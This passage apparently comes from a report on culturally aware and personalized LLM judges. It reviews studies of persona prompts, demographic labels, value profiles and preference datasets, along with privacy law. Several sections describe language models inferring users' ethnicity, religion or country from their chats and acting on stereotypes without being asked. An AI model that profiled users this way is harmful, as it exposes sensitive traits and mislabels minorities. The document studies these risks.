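The studies so far tested how models answer surveys. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead tested multimodal judges, which are models that rate images as well as text. They made 626 images of American or Chinese food, fashion and architecture, and paired each with an evaluative question to be answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Five American and five Chinese annotators answered the same questions. Annotators mostly agreed with others from their own country, but the two groups' ratings had a slight negative correlation (−0.12). One source of disagreement is convenience-store food, which people in the United States associate with low quality and people in mainland China associate with fresh, reliable meals.

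Six judges rated each item with no persona, an American persona or a Chinese persona. On American images, their ratings were slightly closer to those of the American annotators. On Chinese images, their ratings differed from the American annotators' by 1.83 points on average and from the Chinese annotators' by 0.94. This was true of judges from both American and Chinese developers.

The judges' leniency explains part of this. They gave a 1 or 2 in only 6% to 16% of ratings, while the American annotators gave low marks to many of the Chinese images. A judge that rarely gives low marks will agree with the more generous group, whatever it has learned about either culture. Even with the most effective American persona, the judges gave a 1 or 2 to only 22% to 27% of the items that Americans had rated that low.

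Personas moved the ratings in the expected direction, but with an American persona, five of the six judges still rated Chinese images closer to the Chinese consensus than to the American one. Showing the judges five example ratings from one of the two groups made the tilt slightly worse, by about the same amount whichever group the examples came from. A developer can't assume that a judge has adopted a group's standard just because the prompt names the group or includes some of its ratings.

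With only ten annotators, the two groups can't represent two countries. Lee and colleagues also chose many items because they were likely to divide the groups. They used artificial images, although a check with 30 pairs of photographs found a weaker version of the same pattern. The problem with low marks may matter less for a judge that compares two answers directly, which they didn't test. If a judge rates answers A and B separately and rarely gives either less than a 3, its scores can hardly show that one of them would seriously harm Mina.

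Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, ran a larger test on text. They had 23 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, rate how intimate, offensive or polite a text was. The human ratings came from 971 annotators. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each of the five possible ratings, rather than a single answer, and compared these probabilities with the ratings a group gave. To score well on a divided group, a model therefore has to reproduce the disagreement, not just give the group's typical answer.

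Without a profile, the judges were closest to white and college-educated annotators, and matched men and women about equally well. In models trained to follow instructions, adding a profile had little effect on average, but it brought judges closer to majority groups and moved them away from minority groups. Occhipinti and colleagues define minority groups as those that known model biases put at a disadvantage. The harm was greatest for judgments of offensiveness, and larger when the profile combined two attributes.

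One of their examples shows how a group label can remove a disagreement that a judge should preserve. Four women rated a Reddit comment that used strong language to criticize laws about women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle rating and one found it very offensive. Given a profile describing a woman, Llama 70B put 84% on "not offensive at all" and almost nothing on the two most offensive ratings. Four people are too few to establish what women think of the comment, and the researchers used extra checks because many of their groups were this small.

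This is stronger evidence against group labels than a high homogenization rate, because Occhipinti and colleagues compared the judges with each group's actual ratings of the texts. The same models showed no such asymmetry before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so that training may be one cause. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial judges might do better.

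### Training on labels

All these experiments put a label in a prompt and relied on what the model already knew. A developer could instead train a model on ratings from people whose groups are known, so that it learns how the groups differ. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tried this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. Their data were 111,780 ratings from 5,002 Americans, who judged whether online comments were toxic. The basic model learned to predict each annotator's ratings from other ratings by the same person. A second version added a component for each group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same components but assigned people to groups at random.

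The model with real groups did not significantly outperform the basic model or the one with random groups. For women, the basic model scored 62.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives toxic and non-toxic ratings equal weight, compared with 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. Since the basic model already had about 22 ratings from each person, the result shows only that a group added nothing to that information. Orlikowski and colleagues note that they tested one attribute at a time, and that groups might matter more for comments that attack a particular group.

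In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographic labels help a model predict how people will rate content when it has seen none of their earlier ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from 2,614 people across five tasks, including judging offensiveness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions of the model received each annotator's age, gender, race and education, while others received only an ID number.

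For annotators who had appeared in training, the four attributes improved predictions on new texts. The annotator's identification number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the number made no substantial difference. For new annotators, the attributes gave almost no improvement over a model that saw only the text. Knowing someone's country could still help, because country was not among the four attributes and people from different countries may disagree more than the annotators in these datasets did.

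The attributes had helped with familiar annotators mainly when someone's combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data. The model could then use the combination to identify a person whose ratings it had already seen. If Mina were the only 27-year-old Asian woman with a degree among the annotators, the model might predict her ratings well from that description without learning anything that applied to other women who fit it.

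## What privacy problems arise when a system infers a user's culture?

In the experiments above, the researchers supplied the labels. A chatbot in everyday use often has none, because someone like Mina sees no reason to type "I am Korean" when she asks about a job. The system may infer her culture from her name, the languages she writes in, her location, or stored conversations. A judge can then rank answers by the standards of a culture she never mentioned, and she may not know that the system has assigned her to it.

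### How cues add up

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users in Toronto were born in South Korea. Mina asks it to correct a message to her mother in Korean, a request 40 times as common among those users as among everyone else. This raises the odds that she was born there from 1:99 to 40:99, a probability of about 29%. A month later she asks about flights to Seoul for Chuseok, the Korean harvest holiday. If that request is 20 times as common among Korean-born users, treating the two cues as independent raises the odds to 800:99, or 89%. The true probability would be lower because the cues are related, since a woman born in Toronto to Korean parents might also send both messages.

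A system that remembers past conversations can combine details from them to guess a user's culture. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of how users react to such guesses, notes that leakage of personal attributes can accumulate over repeated interactions. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), which describes a self-reinforcing loop of disclosure in AI agents with persistent memory, accounts for this accumulation when it measures disclosure. A judge model checks each message for 24 attributes and counts an attribute as revealed if a careful reader could narrow it down from the message and the earlier dialogue together.

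### What models can infer

In an early demonstration, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine language models on comments from 520 Reddit profiles. The models guessed eight attributes of the writers, including location, income and place of birth. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct overall and 92.7% for place of birth. It linked one commuter's complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" to Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. After the researchers used a commercial tool to remove places, names and dates, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for text without place names.

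These figures probably overstate how well GPT-4 could profile a random person. The researchers picked forums where people were likely to reveal personal details and checked the guesses against their own reading of the profiles, not against anything the writers had reported. The test mostly left out attributes that a human reader couldn't work out. The readers were reasonably sure of a birthplace for only 41 people, and the eight attributes didn't include ethnicity or religion.

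In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated demographic facts about themselves, used Llama 3.3 70B to infer each person's country from the rest, and checked the results against the volunteers' own answers. Llama scored 0.86 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's guesses that are right with the share of each country's users it correctly identifies. A simpler statistical model scored 0.52. When Llama got the country right, it typically needed only the first 5% of the person's messages.

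Some of that success may have come from obvious clues. The paper's introduction describes removing place names, but according to its methods section, the tool that detects them was used only to measure disclosure, so city names may have stayed in the messages. Writing in Portuguese was also enough to suggest Brazil. The study is therefore better evidence about the clues that remain after ordinary redaction than about how much a person's writing style reveals.

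The model's mistakes matter more for a judge, because a judge that relied on its guesses might apply an American standard to a programmer in Lahore. The model correctly identified 95% of the Indian users but only 53% of the Pakistanis, and the reported scores imply that it misidentified about 60 people from the other three countries as Indian. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases, and its explanations often treated fluent English or technical skill as a sign of a Western user.

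Llama's inferences about religion were harder to assess. For 212 of the Indian volunteers, Llama scored 0.71 from their ChatGPT histories and 0.83 from their YouTube searches. If the volunteers' religions matched those of India's population, which is about 80% Hindu, a program that guessed "Hindu" for everyone would also score about 0.71.

All these models guessed because someone asked them to. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied whether models guess unprompted. They used 14,000 scripted conversations in which simulated users asked three small open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and teasing by friends. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect which group the model associated with the user. In Gemma 2, the probe detected "Asian" 7.4% of the time in conversations on neutral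 topics and 98.8% of the time when the user mentioned things stereotypically linked to Asian people, such as a love of miso soup. In Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

The guesses affected some of the answers. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. But asking a chatbot what it has assumed is a poor way to find out, because the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of cases when users asked them directly about their own race.

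Stating an identity didn't always override the model's guess. When users told Gemma they were white and then mentioned things associated with another race, the probe detected the other race more often than the stated one. Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct this by adjusting the model's internal activity towards the stated identity. But when users hadn't stated an identity, adjusting it towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in indirect answers. Larger models may behave differently, and most of the stereotypes were American. Still, such guesses are another way for culture to affect a judge's verdict when the prompt doesn't mention culture.

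### Four kinds of harm

The simplest harm is disclosure, when someone else learns what the system inferred. A stored inference can leak in a data breach, but an assistant can also reveal it in a message it writes for the user. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for the second kind of leak by showing another model only the outgoing message and asking for up to three guesses at the sender's private attributes. A correct guess must name the attribute itself, not just a meal the sender wants. If an assistant remembered that Mina kept a religious diet and mentioned her meals to a new employer, the employer might guess her religion.

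Wrong labels are a separate problem, and they are especially common when a system tries to identify members of a small group. Suppose 1% of users belong to a religious minority, and a classifier recognizes 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it flags 90 members of the minority and 495 other people, so about 85% of the people it flags don't belong. If they never see the label, they can't correct it. They only get advice that doesn't suit them, and they may assume the chatbot gives everyone bad advice.

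Inferring a user's culture correctly can put them in more danger than inferring it wrongly. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* discusses people who don't want their employer to know that they use a gay dating app, or their family to know that they want transition-related care. It also describes a 2025 Hungarian law that restricted Pride events and authorized facial recognition to identify attendees. Members of ethnic and religious minorities can face similar risks, as can people who have quietly left the religion they grew up in. A localizing judge creates a particular risk for dissenters. If it stores both what it expects of a user's group and what the user has said, anyone who obtains both records can list the people who depart most from local norms.

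The fourth harm is reuse. A company that infers Mina's background to give her better advice might later use that inference to choose her advertisements, or pass it to a firm that screens job applicants. Zaman and Garimella point out that companies are adding advertising to chatbots, that researchers share conversation logs, and that courts have ordered companies to keep them.

### Why the purpose of a cue matters

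The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why reusing information can be wrong even if the information isn't secret. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, such as a clinic or a workplace, and that a flow of information violates privacy if it breaks those norms. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness hasn't agreed that the doctor may tell the patient's employer. Nissenbaum describes a flow by whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender passes it on.

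Mina gave the chatbot a Korean text to correct. If a judge later uses that text to decide how much weight her career should have, it turns a sample of her writing into a different kind of information, a guess about her ethnicity and sense of duty. It also changes the terms on which she shared the text, because she asked for help with a message, not for an assessment of what is good for her. If the label then goes to an advertiser, the information has a new recipient.

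The theory is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a clinic. People use the same chatbot for translation, medical questions and career advice, and no settled norms govern what information it may carry from one use to another. Someone who has mentioned a nut allergy would want the chatbot to remember it when suggesting a recipe. For new practices, Nissenbaum asks whether a flow of information serves the purposes and values of the setting. Remembering that Mina reads Korean passes that test if she wants another translation. To pass, a guess about her duties to her parents would have to be accurate and acceptable to her, and the developer can't know whether it is either without asking her.

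### What the law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars them from using it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 9 also prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies. These categories include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, and religious or philosophical beliefs, but the list does not name nationality, language or culture. A record that Mina lives in Canada is therefore usually ordinary personal data. But if a judge uses the label "Korean" to predict her family values, that label is hard to distinguish from a record of her ethnic origin.

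A company can't avoid the rule by inferring such facts instead of asking for them. The leading case is *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). As Van Bael & Bellis explain in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, Lithuanian law required the name of a public official's partner to be published online, which could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. The Court of Justice of the EU held that such data fall under Article 9. According to Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on interpretation of EU GDPR special categories of data*, the ruling means that the word "reveal" covers deductions as well as express statements.

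Reed Smith also finds it unclear where to draw the line. Many surnames suggest an ethnic origin, so a very broad reading would turn ordinary customer lists into sensitive data. A system that deliberately stores an ethnic label is much more clearly handling sensitive data. A wrong label would not help the developer, because in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the same court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

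Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* notes that the company then needs a legal basis under both Article 6, which covers all personal data, and Article 9. For a welfare judge, the most plausible exception in Article 9 is explicit consent. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and for sensitive data the user must also give it in a clear statement. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. The company must be able to prove that the user agreed and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. A line in the terms of service about "personalizing your experience" would not be enough. A request to use Mina's ethnic background when choosing career advice might be, if she could refuse and still use the chatbot.

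These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. The Council of the EU announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament also adopts its position, and it had not done so by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

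One proposed article would link the development and operation of AI to "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy organization noyb objects that the Council's version would presume such an interest and let companies reuse chats from years ago. But legitimate interest is a basis under Article 6, and inferring ethnicity or religion would still need an exception under Article 9.

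The Commission also proposed a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), which would let sensitive data stay in AI datasets and models in certain circumstances if removing it took disproportionate effort, according to European Law Blog. The Council's version adds safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, summarizing the EU data protection authorities' opinion, describes the exception as covering "incidental or residual" data and calls for clarity about its scope. On that reading, the exception might cover a mention of church in an old chat, but probably not inferences about users' religion that a developer has instructed a judge to make.

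Accounts differ on whether the Council would also narrow the definition of personal data. The Paypers reports that it would, while Society for Computers & Law reports that the Council would keep the definition and add a provision on data in which codes replace names. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) partly reconciles the two accounts by explaining that the wording of the definition would stay, but the same coded data could be personal for one organization and not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. An outside firm that judged coded conversations for a chatbot company might then fall outside the GDPR.

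The proposals could also make it harder for users to find out what a company has inferred about them. According to Lewis Silkin, a company could treat an access request as excessive if it could show that the person meant to abuse the right. European Law Blog notes that if a company claims it cannot link data to a person, that person may need to see the data to prove it is about them. Access rights have been useful in practice, for example to Uber drivers who used them to defend workers' rights (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*).

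California's Consumer Privacy Act also lists ethnic origin and religious or philosophical beliefs as sensitive, but companies can generally use such information until a consumer tells them to limit its use. The Act is more explicit than the GDPR about inferences, which it counts as personal information if a company draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see these inferences. Californians therefore have a clearer right than Europeans to see how a system has labeled them, but less protection against being labeled without their consent.

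### Are stated values more private than a country label?

Personalization can raise privacy problems too, even when the judge uses only what Mina has chosen to say, because what she says can reveal far more than her country of birth. Suppose she writes that her career comes first, that she no longer believes in God and hasn't told her parents, and that her father's treatment ends in the spring. These details would help the judge, but they also reveal her religious views, a family secret and her father's health, and her father hasn't agreed to share any of it. Under the GDPR, some of these details would be special-category data, just as an ethnic label would.

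A detailed record of values can also single a person out. Rating ten values from 1 to 5 allows almost ten million possible profiles, about three times the population of Toronto. People's answers cluster, so many would share a profile, and an outsider would need a second record to match a profile to a name. But someone with an unusual combination of values could be the only person with that profile, whereas Mina shares her country of birth with tens of millions of people.

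For some users, a cultural label is still riskier than a record of their personal values. A member of a persecuted minority may have a great deal to fear from a record of her ethnicity, even if a record that she values honesty and hard work poses no risk to her. The risk also depends on how the system gets and keeps the information, and developers can use any of the methods below with either personalization or localization.

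| Method | Data kept | How long | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed preference | The user's own words or choice | One conversation, or until the user deletes it | The user can read, change or withdraw it |
| Stored profile | Facts and guesses from many conversations | Often months or years | Depends on whether the product shows the profile and lets the user correct it |
| Silent inference | Possibly nothing beyond the conversation | Perhaps only while the model replies, but it can guess again next time | Almost none, because the user doesn't know about it |

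Silent inference may keep the least data, but it gives the user the least control. A stored profile is easier to inspect, though deleting it achieves little if the company keeps the conversations, since the system can rebuild it from them. A typed preference gives the most control. It can support localization as easily as personalization, because Mina could choose "South Korea" from a menu if she wanted advice from that point of view. A company that secretly built a profile of her individual values would be personalizing, but it would intrude on her privacy more than a company that asked for her country and stored nothing else.

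### Logged conversations and live ones

A judge that helps a live system choose between answers can use information that lasts only as long as the conversation. If the chatbot shows Mina the assumption behind its advice, she can correct it right away, but a wrong or unwelcome guess can also affect her immediately.

In training, the judge usually scores conversations that ended weeks or months earlier. Users had those conversations to get an answer, so using their words to train a model is a new purpose. Engineers or contractors they have never dealt with may receive the conversations, and a file of culture labels attached to the logs is a new sensitive dataset. Staab and colleagues, and Zaman and Garimella, showed that removing names first helps less than it seems to. If a user later withdraws consent, the company can delete the log, but the trained model keeps whatever it learned from that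 log.

One advantage of training is that the developer doesn't need data on every user. It can pay volunteers to describe their values and say which answers serve them, with their explicit consent to use that data for training. A live system can't use volunteers' data in place of Mina's, because it has to advise her in particular.

Ethnicity labels used in training can also teach a chatbot to act on cues to ethnicity in live use. Suppose the judge receives each user's ethnicity and scores answer B higher for Koreans and answer A higher for everyone else, while the chatbot receives only the messages. If 80% of the career questions that mention Korean food come from users labeled Korean, training pushes the chatbot to give answer B whenever a career question mentions Korean food, including to the other 20%. This can happen even if the developer never asked the chatbot to infer anyone's ethnicity,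 and deleting the labels after training wouldn't undo it.

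## How well can a judge work from what a person says they value?

If Mina told the system what she values, it wouldn't have to guess at her background. A judge would then need to use her words to rank answers A and B. The simplest way is to put a statement she has written, such as "I want interesting work, but I won't leave my parents without help", into the judge's prompt. The developer could instead give the judge pairs of answers she has compared before, along with her choices, or have a language model condense those choices into a short summary of her values. Another option is to fit a reward model to Mina by adjusting its parameters until its scores reproduce her choices.

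A written statement is easy for Mina to check and change, but it may not settle the case, and the one above is compatible with both answers. Past choices are more concrete, but a judge has to work out the reasons behind them. A fitted reward model might pick up tastes she couldn't put into words, but it is a list of numbers, which she can't read to check whether it describes her.

A person may have no preference between two answers, and a judge that must choose will then report a preference the person doesn't have. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) avoids this by splitting the prediction into two steps. The judge reads one person's earlier choices, sometimes with the person's reasons, and predicts whether that person would prefer either of two new answers. It then predicts which one only if it expects a preference.

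### A value profile for Mina

A value profile is a short description, in ordinary language, of the values that seem to explain a person's choices. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models to write and apply these profiles. The encoder reads some of a person's past ratings and writes the profile. The decoder reads the profile and a new question, but not the ratings, and estimates the probability that the person would choose each answer. The researchers trained the decoder on half the people in each dataset and tested it on the other half.

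Suppose Mina has compared four pairs of answers. She preferred a reply that helped her plan monthly visits to her parents over one that suggested moving back in with them. She chose a demanding study plan over an easy one, and a polite note to her landlord over a formal complaint. She also rejected a reply that told her how to run her life. The encoder might write: "Loyal to family, but wants limits on what they can ask. Ambitious. Avoids conflict. Dislikes being told what to do."

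Given this profile, the decoder might put 65% on answer B, because B avoids a confrontation with her parents. But Mina objects when she reads "Avoids conflict". She was polite to her landlord because she couldn't afford to move, and she argues with her family all the time. She deletes the phrase, and the probability of B falls to 50%.

The percentages are invented, but Sorensen and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake. Several different sets of values can explain the same ratings, and the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. A profile in plain language at least lets the user find the error. To check that a reader can follow how profiles affect predictions, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. They used the profiles whose predictions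 differed most, so the effect of a small edit like Mina's might be harder to follow. They did not test whether people feel that their profiles represent them, leaving that for later work.

Sorensen and colleagues measured how much a profile leaves out by comparing it with the ratings it came from. Suppose the decoder typically gives a person's actual answer a probability of 55% with no information about them, 61% with all their ratings, and 59% with only the profile. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the profile has kept about 70% of the improvement gained from the full ratings. The best profiles kept more than 70% in all four of the larger datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. That is a good result for a few lines of text, but it doesn't mean the profile captures 70% of what a person values. If the ratings contain little information about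 the person, a profile can keep most of it and still predict their answers badly.

Demographic facts usually improved the predictions less than profiles did. The exception was a survey of American opinions, where the demographics included political affiliation. Combining profiles with demographics generally worked best.

### From 200 statements to the next answer

Ratings of hateful comments cover only a small part of what someone cares about. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a person's values on some subjects reveal their values on others. They rewrote the answers to 253 World Values Survey questions as statements. For example, if a respondent rated their satisfaction with life at 7 out of 10, the statement says they are "somewhat satisfied" with life. A broader version merges neighbouring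 answers and describes the same person as "satisfied". The dataset, IndieValueCatalog, contains about 242 statements for each of 93,000 people.

Jiang and colleagues gave language models up to 200 statements from one person, then had them pick that person's statement on each of 39 other questions. They used statements from 800 people and repeated the test with three different sets of 39 questions. The models got between 55% and 65% of the broad statements right.

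| Basis for the prediction | Broad statements | Finer statements |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Specially trained Llama 3.1 8B, 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

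GPT-4o did better with 200 statements than with none, and 50 were enough for most of the gain. But always giving the world's most common answer, whoever the person was, would have worked better. On the finer statements, GPT-4o did worse with 200 statements than with demographics alone. The comparison with the most common answer is a little unfair, because finding that answer requires the survey results, which GPT-4o didn't have. Still, a developer who pastes a long list of someone's values into a prompt can't assume the judge will use it well.

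The last two rows show that the statements do contain useful information. One method finds respondents who gave most of the same answers as the person and takes a vote among them. The other trains a small language model on many people's answers and did slightly better with far fewer people for each question.

Training also allows a fairer comparison between statements and demographics. A model trained and tested on people's value statements got 73.5% of the broad statements right, and one trained and tested on demographics got 67.4%. Always choosing the most common answer would get 65.0% right, so demographics added about 2.5 points and value statements about 8.5. This is strong evidence that what people say about themselves is more informative than their group labels. But few users would provide 200 statements, and the best model still got a quarter of the broad answers wrong.

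### What 1,500 people preferred

A welfare judge has to compare answers to a particular message rather than predict someone's opinions about life in general. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected data closer to this kind of comparison. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who described their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. The participants then had 8,011 conversations with 21 models, about a subject of their choice, their values, or something controversial where they lived. At the start of each conversation, they rated up to four models' replies to the same message.

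No model was most people's favourite. In the American sample, the most successful model was the top choice about 45% of the time when it appeared with others, compared with the 25% that an even split among four would give. Some of this variation has nothing to do with values, because a model can answer one question well and another badly. Nearly identical messages give better evidence. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people who asked the same question still preferred different replies.

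The rankings also varied with where people lived. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and a Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. But the rankings also changed a lot between random samples of 100 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Before the conversations, participants rated how important it was for a chatbot to be factual, creative, in line with their values and so on. Afterwards, they rated how much those qualities had mattered when they chose a reply. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. The researchers suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task might explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a judge that relied on the first ratings would often have given too much or too little weight to what mattered in a particular conversation. All the participants used English,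 and the models were told to reply in 50 words or fewer, so the results may not apply to long advice about a decision like Mina's.

Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the participants back for *PRISM-X*. After rereading their old descriptions of how a chatbot should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with one's own words is easier than writing the same thing again, so the 92% figure may overstate how stable their views were.

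Participants' choices were less consistent than their principles. After talking to four models, they scored each conversation and ranked the models. They ranked the highest-scoring model first only 68.8% of the time, even though they did both in the same session. Agreement might well be lower if the scoring and ranking were a day or a week apart. Mina could hold the same general view of her career for years and still prefer answer A on Monday and answer B on Sunday. A judge that correctly predicts her Monday choice will then look wrong on Sunday, though it hasn't misunderstood her values.

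### Judges that can abstain

In early tests, judges given information about the user often guessed wrong. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave language models a description of a real person and asked which of two answers that person had preferred. GPT-4, the best of the four models overall, was right 72.8% of the time on conversations from PRISM and 63.5% on OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions.

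People who read the same personas did about as well as GPT-4. On 300 of the survey questions, their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. This suggests that the personas lacked the necessary information. Dong and colleagues call this problem persona sparsity, and give the example that knowing someone is a doctor tells you little about what they like to drink.

The researchers then asked each judge to rate its certainty from 1 to 100. When GPT-4 reported a certainty of at least 80, its accuracy rose to 90.8% on PRISM and 80.4% on OpinionQA. A developer could have the judge abstain below that threshold, but only about 12% of the PRISM cases and 16% of the OpinionQA cases met it, so the judge would give no verdict on most pairs. Offering a tie as a third option worked less well because the models rarely chose it.

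A further test shows that a judge can be confident and correct with little information about the person. Dong and colleagues reduced each persona to the person's religion. On PRISM, GPT-4's overall accuracy stayed at about 73%, and it still made 92 highly certain predictions, compared with 120 when it had the full persona. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two answers is often so much better that almost anyone would prefer it. OpinionQA has no such easy cases, and GPT-4's certainty there did reflect how much information it had. The number of highly certain predictions fell from 480 with the full persona to 10 with religion alone, out of about 3,000.

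If a judge abstains whenever it is unsure, many of the pairs left for training will be ones that most people would rank the same way, and the chatbot will learn little from those about how to treat users differently. The judge would probably exclude Mina's pair, even though a personalizing judge is meant for cases like hers. Abstaining still avoids training the chatbot on a guess, and the developer could use the rejected pairs to find out which questions to ask users.

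### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer judges score higher on some tests, but the tests measure different things. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports 93.8% accuracy on the CCAT dataset for a reward model trained for personalization. High accuracy on one dataset may not transfer to another. GPT-4 scored 94.6% on one of Dong and colleagues' datasets, in which one answer plainly matched the persona, but 59.1% on another, in which people reacted to upsetting news.

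*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers that were both meant to be good, though only one met a particular user's needs. Each of the 2,830 questions came with a list of what the asker wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human raters gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the second about 1.5. The best judge's accuracy ranged from 72.4% on arts and entertainment to 75.9% on lifestyle and personal development.

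The judges in this comparison, however, had no information about the user. Ma and colleagues left the profiles out because adding them in raw form made standard reward models less accurate. The judges could still beat chance because what one person wants from an answer overlaps with what most people want. The raters also rated the second kind of answer somewhat less helpful in general, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with about 4.9. The score of 75.9% is therefore a baseline that a personalizing judge should beat, not a measure of how well judges can account for individual preferences. Gemini 3 Flash was the best judge, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote all the answers.

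Results with real users are less encouraging. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), people used a research assistant that built profiles of them and wrote personalized reports. Four language models then tried to predict whether the users had liked particular outputs. The models had the same context as the users and six examples for each prediction, but did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

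Kirk, Liu and colleagues also tested a personalized judge, using GPT-4o. It read a participant's demographics, values and wishes for a chatbot, then ranked the participant's four conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68.8% for the participants' own consistency. But when the researchers combined all the rankings, the judge's scores for the four models correlated with the participants' at 0.99. As with country averages, a judge can agree closely with a whole population and still be wrong about many individuals. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones might do better.

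The order of the conversations also affected the judge. It ranked the first one best in 33.8% of trials and the last one best in 15.0%, though the order was random. If a judge has a similar bias, Mina's verdict might depend on whether the developer's software listed answer A or answer B first.

The same experiment measured how much users gain from a model fitted to them personally. The researchers trained one model on everyone's pooled choices from PRISM, and another that also had a set of learned numbers for each person, which adjusted the replies to their taste. Participants compared these two with the original model and with one that had a description of the user in its prompt. They didn't know which model was which.

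On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the original and the personal one 5.8 points above it. So most of the benefit came from learning what people in general liked, and fitting the individual added only about 1.5 points. The model with a description in its prompt scored 3.6 points below the original, largely because it gave shorter replies. The models were small, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and much larger ones may make better use of a description. The gain from fitting the individual could also be small even if people's values differ widely, because a pooled model can respond to differences in what people ask, and many requests don't raise a conflict of values.

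### Users who have said little

None of these methods can do much for someone who has just opened an account. The personally fitted model gives a new user a generic set of numbers learned from everyone in the training data, so it applies the same standard to every new user until they have supplied some choices.

A few statements may not be enough either. In the toy calculation, answer A is better for Mina if her weight on directing her own life is above 0.57. Suppose her weight is 0.65, and each thing she says gives an estimate of it that is typically off by 0.4. A judge that averages these estimates would wrongly pick B 42% of the time after one statement, 35% after four, 22% after sixteen and 6% after sixty-four. This assumes the errors are independent. If Mina writes everything on the same bad evening, the estimates will share an error, and averaging more of them won't remove it.

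A judge could learn more from one direct question about the decision than from dozens of general remarks. If she says she would regret turning this job down more than quarreling with her parents, that is nearly the comparison the judge needs.

The opposite mistake is to apply a stored value where it isn't relevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who likes a lively home full of people and later asks for a Valentine's gift for a moody cat. The preference is accurate, but an assistant that used it to suggest a party would be misapplying it. If Mina once said she wanted shorter answers to coding questions, a judge shouldn't mark down a careful reply about her parents for its length.

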